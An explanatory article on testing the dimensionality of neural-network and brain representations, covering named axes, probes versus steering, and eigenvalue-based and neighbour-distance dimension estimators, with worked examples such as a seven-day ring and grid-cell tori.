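# Testing the Dimensionality of Neural Representations Instead of Assuming Human-Chosen Axes

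## Named axes and the several meanings of dimension

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, one for each of its units, called the layer's activation for that input. The activation of a layer with 4,096 units can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Neuroscientists treat brain recordings the same way, with the firing rates of 149 neurons at one moment making a point in a space of 149 dimensions. A range of inputs produces a cloud of such points, called the representation. Researchers who study dimensionality ask how many coordinates it takes to describe that cloud and which coordinates describe it best.

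Researchers in interpretability, the effort to understand what networks learn and why they behave as they do, often pick a concept such as kindness or truth, find a corresponding direction in the representation space, and measure every activation along it. A direction that a person has chosen and labelled in this way is called a named axis. Measuring along it reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation to one that is easy to read. But this practice assumes that the representation has few dimensions and that the labels fit them, and both assumptions can be tested by measurement.

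### Building a named axis

Many individual units respond to several unrelated concepts, so a unit often can't serve as the axis for a single concept. In transformers, the design behind today's language models, the layers also communicate through a shared running sum called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that no operation in the residual stream singles out the axes of the units. A concept may therefore lie along any direction, and researchers have to find which one.

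The simplest recipe subtracts averages. A researcher collects examples that show the concept and examples that lack it, runs both sets through the network, and takes the mean activation of each set, μ₁ and μ₀. The axis is the difference between them:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

The position of any activation h on the axis is its projection:

s(h) = (h − m) · v / ‖v‖

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and m is the point the researcher takes as zero, often the overall mean.

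Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built a kind–cruel axis from ten pairs of antonyms. They subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, scaled each difference to length one, and averaged the ten results. They did the same for 27 other scales, such as foolish–wise, and projected 301 words onto every scale. The construction is the same as for activations, except that their vectors came from the model's embedding matrix, a fixed table with one entry per word or word fragment, and they also divided each projection by the length of the word's vector, which makes it a cosine.

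The other common method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight, adds the products, and predicts from the total whether the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions match the labels as well as possible, and the list of weights then serves as the axis. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), 50 synthetic examples on each side are enough to produce an axis by either method.

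The two recipes can give quite different axes from the same examples. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and the means of the two sets differ by 2 on the first and by 1 on the second. Within each set, the standard deviation is 4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The mean difference, (2, 1), points mostly along the first coordinate. For bell-shaped scatter of this kind, dividing each difference by its variance gives the axis of the best linear classifier, (2/16, 1/1), which is almost entirely the second coordinate. The two sets are 0.62 standard deviations apart along the mean difference and 1.12 apart along the classifier's axis. In general, the classifier's axis is w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within the sets, and statisticians call w the Fisher discriminant.

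Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They moved step by step from a direction close to the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference. On the direction that read each concept best, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 96 to 98 percent of the time. On the mean difference, this fell to 60 to 89 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance.

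Both recipes also mix into the axis any other differences between the two sets of examples. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common ones. If the truthful sentences are longer than the false ones, the axis is partly a length axis, even though it is labeled only "truth".

Two further methods find directions without labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small model that learns a large dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has units, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of only a few of them. A person may name the directions that either method finds, but only afterwards.

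Steering uses an axis to change a model's activations rather than to measure them. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the axis v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, and observes how the output changes.

The linear representation hypothesis underlies most of this work. In its plain form, the hypothesis is that a network represents a concept as a direction, so projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation strengthens the concept. Some versions of the hypothesis are much stronger than others, and Barez and colleagues judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. A substantial fraction of the work they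 reviewed uses the hypothesis as a working assumption to justify probes, SAEs and steering.

### Readable, exhaustive, used

An analysis that places activations on a true–false axis can involve three separate claims. The weakest is that the concept is readable from the axis, meaning that scores along it separate true statements from false ones. A stronger claim is that the chosen axes are exhaustive, capturing all the variation relevant to the question. The third is that the network's later layers use an activation's position along the axes to produce the output. Checking the scores on new examples tests only readability, which implies neither of the other two claims.

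*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions. Accuracy therefore cannot show which direction, if any, the network relies on. To find that direction, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the effect on the network's behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker did this with the same family of directions, setting the steering strengths so that each direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, steering with the most accurate probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as far as steering with the mean difference did. For sentiment, the most accurate probe direction had 0.99 to 1.11 times the effect of the mean difference. So a direction that is good for reading a concept may steer the model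 well or poorly, and its reading accuracy doesn't predict which.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the prompt told the model to answer deceptively. They used an SAE to split the activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly a small change in each moved the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give just two or three. Removing 16 of these shared features flipped the model's answer on 13 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for 16 random features.

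The probe-only features did have a large effect on the probe's own score, about five times that of the shared features. On held-out statements the contrast was weaker, 12 percent of answers against 8.5, so the probe-only features do have some effect on the answers. The probe as a whole also pointed in a direction already known to affect the model's behaviour. Intervening along an axis can therefore change what a model does even when much of what the axis measures contributes little to the output.

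The answer can also differ between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers relations between a category and its members. In two Llama models, the relation was readable and its directions moderately influenced the predicted words. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often still readable, but its directions influenced the predicted words only weakly.

Named axes are also not exhaustive, because projecting a representation onto a handful of them discards everything perpendicular to them. A probe's accuracy measures only how well it recovers the distinction in its labels. An axis that perfectly separates true statements from false ones may carry no information about their topic, language or tone. Whether that loss matters depends on the question being studied and can't be determined from the axis's accuracy.

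Very large sets of directions can also be incomplete. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, describes an SAE that resolved 13 million features in one of the company's Claude models. Some of these features represented San Francisco neighbourhoods. The model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections there, from which Chris Olah, who wrote the note, estimated that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. The estimate is rough and rests on a few examples, but it suggests how much a list of a dozen named axes might leave out.

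### Ambient, linear and intrinsic dimension

We can't tell whether a set of axes is exhaustive without knowing how many dimensions there are. "Dimension" has at least three meanings here, and Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, uses a sheet of paper to distinguish them. A printed sheet is nearly flat, so two numbers, across and down, locate any letter on it. If the sheet is folded into an origami crane, it takes up three dimensions of the room, but two numbers still locate any letter on the paper.

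The folded paper's intrinsic dimension is two, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the shape, even a curved one. Its linear dimension is three, the number of straight directions needed to hold the shape. Neuroscientists call this the embedding dimension. The ambient dimension is the size of the whole space that contains the shape. For a network, this is the number of units in the layer, and for a brain recording, it is the number of neurons. PCA would find the crane's three dimensions, but reading the article on the paper would take a nonlinear method that can unfold it.

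Grid cells, a real example, are neurons in the brain's entorhinal cortex that fire whenever an animal stands at one of many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded many hundreds of these cells in three rats, including one group of 149 with the same spacing. Because the pattern repeats, the joint activity of a group reveals where the rat is within one repeating tile, but not which tile it is in. Opposite edges of the tile therefore correspond to the same activity, and gluing them together produces a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

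To check that the activity had the shape of a torus, the researchers reduced it to six principal components and counted its holes. They placed a small ball around each point, let all the balls grow, and recorded which gaps stayed open longest. A torus has one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity. The activity of all six groups of cells showed these features while the rats foraged in an open arena.

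For the group of 149 cells, the ambient dimension is therefore 149, the linear dimension about six, and the intrinsic dimension two. In the ideal case, the linear dimension is six because each cell's hexagonal pattern is the sum of three waves that cross at 60 degrees. The cells share the same pattern, shifted by different amounts, and any shifted wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine. Every cell's firing is then a mixture of the same six components, a sine and a cosine for each of the three waves.

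Gardner and colleagues chose six components because their link to the rat's location dropped sharply after the sixth. They suggest that the later components may vary with something else that nobody has identified. Six is therefore the linear dimension of only the part of the activity related to location.

The activity of these grid cells lies on a torus. The room's two coordinates, the obvious choice of named axes, match the torus in number of dimensions but not in shape. In the open arena, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than position in the room did for five of the six groups. The torus also persisted in most of the groups during sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same two-dimensional surface in head-fixed mice running on a wheel. A researcher who took the axes from that task would have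 chosen only distance along the track and missed one of the two coordinates.

Perich holds that none of the three numbers is best, since each suits a different purpose. The lowest number is not always the most informative. Points close together on a curved surface have nearly parallel activations, and a network that must distinguish them may bend the surface through extra dimensions. Olah raises this possibility in the *Circuits Updates* and warns that variation outside the first few principal components looks like noise but may be essential to the geometry.

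### Seven days on a ring

Suppose a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, which lies in some plane within a layer of 4,096 units. Real models contain such circles, and Lee and colleagues list them for days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Each day's position can be measured along two perpendicular directions in the plane, one of which runs from the centre through Monday.

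| Day | Angle | Along the Monday axis | Perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.623 | 0.782 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.223 | 0.975 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.901 | −0.434 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.623 | −0.782 |

The ambient dimension is 4,096. The linear dimension is 2, because no straight line can hold a circle and a plane can. The participation ratio, a soft count of linear dimensions, agrees. It is the squared sum of the variances along the principal components, divided by the sum of their squares. Here the variance is ½ in each of the two directions and zero in all the others, so the ratio is (½ + ½)² / (¼ + ¼) = 2. The intrinsic dimension is 1, since the angle alone locates a point on the circle. (Seven isolated points have, strictly speaking, no dimension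 at all. The 1 belongs to the circle, and it means something if the network also fills in the gaps, for instance by placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday.)

The usual recipe for a named Monday axis is to subtract the mean of the other six days, (−1/6, 0), from Monday's (1, 0). This leaves (7/6, 0), which is the Monday axis of the table. Any cut-off between 0.623 and 1 on this axis separates Monday from every other day. But the axis captures only half the variance, and it cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday (both at 0.623), Wednesday from Saturday (both at −0.223), or Thursday from Friday (both at −0.901).

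The network also could not count days using the Monday axis alone. Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.623 on this axis, but two days after Tuesday is Thursday, at −0.901, and two days after Sunday is Tuesday, at 0.623. No rule that uses only the starting value can get both answers right. A network that counts days correctly must also use the perpendicular direction, however well the Monday axis performs as a probe.

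The exact ties depend on the axis running straight through a day. Tilting it 10 degrees towards Tuesday gives all seven days different values, in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. The axis still captures half the variance, but Wednesday's nearest neighbour on it is Saturday, three days away. Adding a second axis, such as one through Tuesday, recovers the days' full arrangement, because any two directions in the plane that aren't on the same line are enough to locate every point in it.

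## Counting the linear directions a representation uses

The seven days in the ring example vary along only two of 4,096 directions, so every way of counting gives two. In real activations, variance usually declines gradually over hundreds of directions, so a researcher has to decide which of them to count.

### Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix

Put the activations for P inputs into a table Φ with one row per input and one column for each of the Q units, and subtract each column's mean. The covariance of two units is the average, over all inputs, of the product of their centred values. The covariances of all pairs form a Q × Q matrix:

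C = ΦᵀΦ / P

The diagonal of C holds each unit's variance, and the other entries measure how much two units rise and fall together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, the directions u for which Cu = λu. The eigenvalue λ is the variance along u. If two units each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The first is the variance along the direction in which both units rise together, and the second is the variance along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. The eigenvalues add up to 4, as do the units' variances. Keeping the components with the largest eigenvalues gives the best low-dimensional approximation to the data in squared error (*Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, 2025).

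The eigenvalue spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in decreasing order. Rotating the coordinates leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't depend on which axes people choose to name. Rescaling individual units can change it, however. In *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021) multiplied each of 96 simulated recording channels by a random number between 1 and 10. Most of the methods they tested then gave a lower estimate of the dimension for the same underlying signals.

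### Cut-offs and the participation ratio

The strictest count is the rank, the number of eigenvalues above zero. It is of little use on real data, because even slight noise in every unit raises it to the number of units. Researchers more often count the components needed to reach a share of the total variance, which they choose by convention. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity*, a study of a brain-computer interface, uses 80 percent. Altan and colleagues used 90 percent because it gave the correct count on their simplest simulated data, a check that is impossible on a real recording.

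The participation ratio from the ring example needs no cut-off:

γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and positive and the rest are zero, γ equals D. Making one of the zero eigenvalues slightly positive raises the rank by one but barely changes γ.

γ can also mislead because it gives small eigenvalues little weight. If a representation has one eigenvalue of 10 and ninety of 0.1, the eigenvalues sum to 19 and their squares to 100.9, so γ = 361/100.9, or about 3.6. The other counts are far higher.

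| Way of counting | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Eigenvalues above zero | 91 |
| Components holding 90% of the variance | 72 |
| Components holding 80% of the variance | 53 |
| Participation ratio | 3.6 |

The eigenvalues do not drop after the third or fourth component. The ratio is low because squaring makes the largest eigenvalue contribute 100 of the 100.9 in the denominator. The ratio for the other ninety directions alone would be 90. In many datasets the ratio is a fair guide, and that number of leading components holds 70 to 80 percent of the variance. Here the first component leaves out 47 percent and even the best four axes leave out 46 percent, so a researcher who took 3.6 to mean that four named axes are enough would lose almost half of the variance.

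### Too few samples

The eigenvalues of a sample also differ from those of the population it came from. Suppose activations follow a Gaussian distribution that spreads evenly over d dimensions, with variance 1 in each. The true participation ratio is d. In a sample of P activations, some directions look longer than others by chance. The eigenvalues still average 1, but their squares average about 1 + d/P, and the ratio becomes

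d² / (d(1 + d/P)) = dP / (d + P)

With d = 50 dimensions and P = 50 samples, the sample eigenvalues run from near 0 to near 4, and the ratio is about 25, half the true value. With 10 samples the ratio is about 8, and reaching 45 takes 450 samples. The ratio can't exceed the number of samples, and this limit also hides differences between representations. With 50 samples, a 1,000-dimensional representation has a ratio of about 48, less than twice the 25 of a 50-dimensional one.

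Brain recordings sample neurons as well as stimuli. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate law for the ratio that researchers get by applying the formula directly to the recorded table:

1/γ_naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/γ

The reciprocal of the naive ratio is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the number of stimuli, the number of neurons and the true dimension, so the smallest of the three has the most influence. With 50 stimuli, 50 neurons and a true dimension of 50, the naive ratio is about 17. The law assumes that all three numbers are large and that the rows of the table have similar vector lengths, as do the columns. If a few inputs produce much larger activations than the rest, the sample behaves as though it had fewer inputs, and the bias gets worse.

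Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reached the same dependence on the number of neurons, N, by writing the ratio in terms of the covariance matrix's entries:

γ = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, m the average covariance and s the standard deviation of the covariances, each divided by the average variance. As N grows, the ratio approaches 1/(m² + s²). For example, if all neurons have the same variance, m is 0 and s is 0.1, the ratio is 50 for 100 neurons, 91 for 1,000 and 99 for 10,000. So correlations that look negligible for any one pair of neurons can limit a very large population to about 100 dimensions.

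Dahmen and colleagues used the formula to extrapolate dimensionality from 275 neurons to 10,000. They checked the extrapolation on recordings from mouse frontal cortex that were large enough to measure dimensionality at both sizes. On average, the measured value was within one standard deviation of the extrapolated value. The extrapolation assumes that the unrecorded neurons have the same covariance statistics as the recorded ones.

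### Averaging over distinct inputs and units

Chun and colleagues correct the bias without assuming any particular distribution of activations. Their method starts from the overlap of two inputs i and j, which is the product of their activations averaged over the units:

k(i, j) = average over α of Φ_iα Φ_jα

If we ignore centring, the participation ratio is the square of the average k(i, i), divided by the average of k(i, j)² over all pairs of inputs. The naive calculation is biased because it includes pairs in which i and j are the same input.

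If 50 activations of length 1 point in random directions in 50 dimensions, the squared overlap of two different activations averages 1/50. The 2,450 pairs of different activations therefore contribute about 49 to the denominator. Each activation's squared overlap with itself is 1, so the 50 self-pairs add another 50, roughly doubling the denominator. The naive ratio is 2,500/99, or about 25. Leaving out the self-pairs gives 2,450/49, which is the true 50.

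Units need the same treatment, because squaring an overlap multiplies two averages over units, which pairs each unit with itself as well as with the others. The corrected denominator therefore averages Φ_iα Φ_jα Φ_iβ Φ_jβ only over terms where i differs from j and α differs from β, and the corrected numerator averages Φ_iα² Φ_jβ² over the same terms. If inputs and units are drawn independently, each average has the correct expected value.

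Centring subtracts each column's mean, which includes every input, so it makes all the rows depend on one another. Chun and colleagues instead write the centring out algebraically, which adds averages over three and four distinct inputs. Their estimator needs at least four inputs and two units. Their code, documented in PyPI's *Sample-size invariant measure of dimensionality*, requires raw activations rather than centred ones. A small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased.

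Noise, by contrast, raises the count. If each measurement is a true value x plus a random error e, its square averages x² plus the variance of e, and independent noise in every unit looks like extra dimensions. Chun and colleagues remove this noise with a second trial of the same inputs on the same units, an idea from earlier work on mouse visual cortex that used cross-validated PCA. In every product, they take one factor from each trial. Since (x + e₁)(x + e₂) averages x² when the two errors are independent, the noise drops out. This works for both additive and multiplicative noise. Slow drift over a recording session affects both trials alike, so some of it remains.

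### Tests on simulated data, brains and Llama 3

On simulated data with a true dimension of 50, the corrected estimator recovered the right value over wide ranges of P and Q, with slight errors only when P or Q was very small.

The true dimension of brain recordings is unknown, so Chun and colleagues tested how stable the estimates were. They used four datasets of responses to natural images: calcium imaging from mouse visual cortex, electrode recordings from two visual areas in macaques, and fMRI scans of a human visual area. They drew smaller and smaller subsets of each dataset and measured how far each estimate moved from its value on the full dataset. The estimate corrected for both inputs and units moved least in every case. Correcting only for inputs kept the estimate stable as the number of images changed but not as the number of neurons did, and correcting only for neurons did the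 reverse. Stability is weaker evidence than accuracy, because an estimator that always returned the same number would also be stable. The evidence that the estimator is accurate comes from its derivation and the simulations, and the brain data show that it behaves as expected on real recordings.

Every unit in a language model can be recorded, so only the inputs are a sample. Chun and colleagues ran Meta's Llama 3 on 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, Japanese, Turkish and Greek, and recorded the 4,096-dimensional activation vector at the last token of each sentence. As expected, correcting for inputs alone worked as well as the full correction, while correcting for units alone did no better than the naive ratio.

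With only 48 sentences per language, the naive ratio was far too low in every layer. It still showed the right overall profile, with dimension rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but it hid finer differences that the corrected estimator revealed. Under the bias formula, true dimensions of 50 and 100 would give naive values of about 24 and 32 at 48 samples, so a doubling looks like an increase of a third. Comparing layers by their naive ratios may therefore rank them correctly but understate the differences between them.

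The same correction can be used to estimate the local dimension of a curved shape, because small regions of the shape are nearly flat. For each activation, Chun and colleagues kept only the neighbours within a radius r and computed the corrected ratio for that group, then averaged the results over all activations. They shrank r until the groups reached the minimum of four points. The naive ratio is useless for such small groups because it can't exceed the number of points.

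On test data from a curved surface of known dimension, with noise in every unit at roughly 30 percent of the signal, the local estimate approached the true dimension as the radius shrank. TwoNN, a popular method that infers intrinsic dimension from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave a much higher estimate because noise scatters points in all directions at the very short distances it relies on. On recordings from macaque visual cortex, the local estimate was again far below TwoNN's, though the true dimension there is unknown. The local method takes more computation, since a researcher has to repeat it over many radii and check that the estimate settles.

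### Comparing eigenvalues with shuffled data

Parallel analysis addresses a different problem. Even if the units had nothing to do with each other, a finite sample would produce some large eigenvalues by chance. The psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965 to keep only the components that exceed this chance level, and the usual version today estimates that level by shuffling:

1. Shuffle each column of the table separately, so that every unit keeps its own values but in a random order across inputs.
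2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled table, and repeat with fresh shuffles.
3. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue exceeds a chosen percentile of the first eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.
4. Compare the second eigenvalue with the shuffled second eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

Altan and colleagues used 200 shuffles and set the threshold at the 95th percentile. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) uses 19 shuffles by default, and the real eigenvalue must exceed the corresponding eigenvalue from every shuffle. With uncorrelated data, the first component would pass that test about one time in twenty.

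Parallel analysis can reject a component that a simpler rule would keep. One dataset in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contains AI models' scores on six benchmarks. An old rule of thumb keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above 1, the average for a correlation matrix. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the rule would have kept that component. Parallel analysis rejected it because 1.49 was below 1.92, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue over 10,000 shuffles. With so few benchmarks and models, this result shows only that a second factor can't be distinguished from chance in these scores, not that it is absent.

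For decades parallel analysis worked well in practice without a theory behind it. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, explained its success by modeling the data as a few shared signals plus independent noise in each unit. Shuffling breaks up the signals but leaves the noise unchanged, so the shuffled eigenvalues estimate the noise level. He proved that under this model, if there are many units relative to samples and each component involves more than a handful of units, the method finds every component clearly above the noise, though it misses smaller ones.

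Parallel analysis can miss low-variance directions, as the earlier spectrum of one eigenvalue of 10 and ninety of 0.1 shows. Suppose the layer has 91 units, the direction with variance 10 involves all of them equally, and the sample is very large. Each unit then has a variance of 19/91, or about 0.21. Shuffling removes the correlations between units but keeps their variances, so all the shuffled eigenvalues are about 0.21. The real second eigenvalue is only 0.1, so parallel analysis counts one dimension. The other ninety directions are equivalent to independent variation of 0.1 in each unit, which the method treats as noise. This may be right for an electrode recording, but a network's activations contain no measurement noise, and the same variation could carry information about the input.

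A strong direction can also hide a weaker shared one, an effect statisticians call shadowing. If one of the small eigenvalues rose from 0.1 to 0.2, twice the background level, parallel analysis would still miss it because the shuffled level would remain 0.21. If the strong direction had a variance of only 0.1, the shuffled level would drop to about 0.10, and the method would find the 0.2 direction.

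Jha (2026), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals*, simulated 12 factors and found that making one six times as strong as the others shifted the shuffled values upwards in the same way, as did noise with frequent extreme values. To correct this, Jha replaces each number with its rank within its column before shuffling, and proves that the resulting count converges to the correct one under weaker conditions than ordinary parallel analysis requires. Ranking limits the influence of extreme values but discards the distances between activations, so the result describes the spectrum of the ranks, not of the original activations.

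How much these weaknesses matter depends on the data. Altan and colleagues simulated recordings from six hidden signals and tested all three methods. When the signals combined linearly and without noise, the 90 percent variance cut-off, the participation ratio and parallel analysis all gave a count of about six. Strong curvature made all three overcount, some by more than 400 percent, as expected of methods that count straight directions. Parallel analysis was the most accurate of the three and tolerated mild curvature, while the variance cut-off was the least accurate method in the study. Even parallel analysis overcounted when the data were noisy.

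### Variance and importance

Even an exact, noise-free spectrum of the covariance matrix doesn't show which directions the network uses, because later layers can amplify a small signal or ignore a large one, and the covariance matrix doesn't include their weights. If the next layer multiplies a direction of variance 0.1 by 10 and a direction of variance 10 by 0.1, the first contributes a variance of 10 to the result and the second only 0.1.

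*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two independent yes-or-no features of its input. One was an easy, linear function of the input, and the other was a complicated, nonlinear function. The network reported both without error on new inputs. In the layer just before the output, where each answer required only a weighted sum, the linear feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance and the nonlinear feature for about 5 percent. Along the top principal components, the activations formed clear clusters by the linear feature, and the nonlinear feature had no visible effect. Keeping only those components would therefore discard one of the two features the network computes.

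Part of the imbalance arises because networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also build up a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Interventions in the original experiments (*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, 2024) confirmed that the representations of both features affected the network's answers.

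Directions with large variance can likewise be of little use for a given task. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023) trained simple classifiers on the principal components of a vision network's layers. In the second half of the network, the components needed for 90 percent of the classification accuracy held only 20 to 40 percent of the variance. In intermediate layers, adding low-variance components improved one of the classifiers. A fixed variance cut-off would therefore have kept many unneeded directions in some layers and dropped useful ones in others. Like the accuracy of any probe, these results show what an outside classifier can read from the activations, not what the network uses.

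## Estimating intrinsic dimension and testing the estimators

Estimates based on eigenvalues overstate the number of coordinates needed to describe a curved representation, such as the ring of days or the grid-cell torus. Most methods for estimating intrinsic dimension instead use distances between neighbouring points, because a smooth surface is nearly flat over short distances.

### The ratio of two distances

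Suppose the activations lie on a d-dimensional surface, with roughly constant density around one of them, x. Let r₁ be the distance from x to its nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to its second-nearest. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around x. The volume of a ball is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/t of x with probability (1/t)^d. The ratio μ = r₂/r₁ therefore satisfies

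P(μ > t) = t^(−d)

For half of all points on a line, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest. The same is true of a quarter of points on a plane and about one in a million points in 20 dimensions.

Taking logarithms gives P(log μ > s) = e^(−ds), an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average log ratio over N points estimates 1/d, and its reciprocal estimates the dimension:

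d̂ = N / Σ log μᵢ

If the mean log ratio is 0.05, meaning the second neighbour is typically about 5 percent farther than the first, the estimate is 20. The density cancels out because packing the points more tightly shortens both distances by the same factor. The density only has to be constant out to the second neighbour.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced this method as TwoNN. Their version fits a straight line to the distribution of the log ratios, which gives the same answer in large samples, and leaves out the largest tenth of the ratios. With 2,500 points, it gave 2.01 for a rolled-up sheet and 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces they joined to remove the edges. Leaving out the largest ratios matters when the data have many outliers: for one such 20-dimensional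 cloud, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

### Larger neighbourhoods

The statisticians Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel had already proposed a maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) in 2004, which picks the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. It uses the k nearest neighbours of each point. If Tᵢ is the distance to the i-th of them, the estimate at x is

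d̂(x) = (k − 1) / Σ log(T_k / Tᵢ), summing over i from 1 to k − 1

As before, given T_k, the nearer neighbours are spread evenly through the ball of that radius, so each log ratio averages 1/d. With k = 2, each point has only one log ratio, and the reciprocal of its average over all points is the TwoNN estimate. A larger k reduces the random error but requires the density to be constant and the surface nearly flat over a larger region.

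Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, generalised TwoNN in another way. Their estimator, Gride, compares any two neighbours, the n₁-th and the n₂-th. Under the same assumptions, the ratio μ of their distances has the probability density

f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / (B(n₂ − n₁, n₁) μ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1))

where the beta function B makes the total probability 1. For n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 this reduces to d/μ^(d+1), the TwoNN case. For other choices a computer usually has to search for the best d. Researchers normally set n₂ = 2n₁, and then a rough check is possible by hand. Twice as many neighbours fill twice the volume, so the ratio should be near 2^(1/d). If the 64th neighbour is 3.5 percent farther away than the 32nd, d is about 20.

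Distant neighbours help because noise can severely inflate TwoNN estimates. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports 2- to 18-fold inflation with 500 noisy samples. Facco and colleagues dealt with this by thinning out the sample, which moves neighbours farther apart. They scattered 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate levelled off at 2 with about 1,000 of the points and rose with more, because neighbours were then close enough for the noise to matter. For images of the handwritten digit 2, the estimate was steady at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images and higher with all 1,032.

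Gride covers the same range of scales without discarding points. The usual advice is to pick a k at which the estimate is stable, and both *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) follow it. The 2024 paper finds the stable range by visual inspection, which leaves some room for judgement.

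### Profiles across layers

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known finding from these estimators. In trained image classifiers, the estimated dimension rose over the early layers and then fell towards the output, staying orders of magnitude below the number of units. Networks with a lower estimated dimension in the last hidden layer tended to classify new images more accurately. The rise and fall did not appear in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels.

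Language models have a similar profile. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, ran six models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and collected about 1,800 activations per layer. The TwoNN estimate peaked in the middle layers at 19.2 to 22.1, though the ambient dimension ranged from 768 to 2,048. The MLE peaked at 23.1 to 29.8 on the same activations. For a dimension of 20 and 1,800 independent points, the random error of TwoNN is only about half a dimension, so the choice of estimator affects the result far more than sampling error does. The close agreement between models may partly reflect that all six were run on the same kind of text.

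Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and applied all three estimators to the activations at the last token, where the model has to answer. The estimated dimension again rose and then fell across the layers, most clearly in the outputs of the feedforward blocks. The researchers also converted each layer's activations into predicted words, and in most models confident answers first appeared close to the layer where the dimension peaked. They did not intervene on the dimension to see whether the answers changed, so the result shows only that the two events occur at similar depths.

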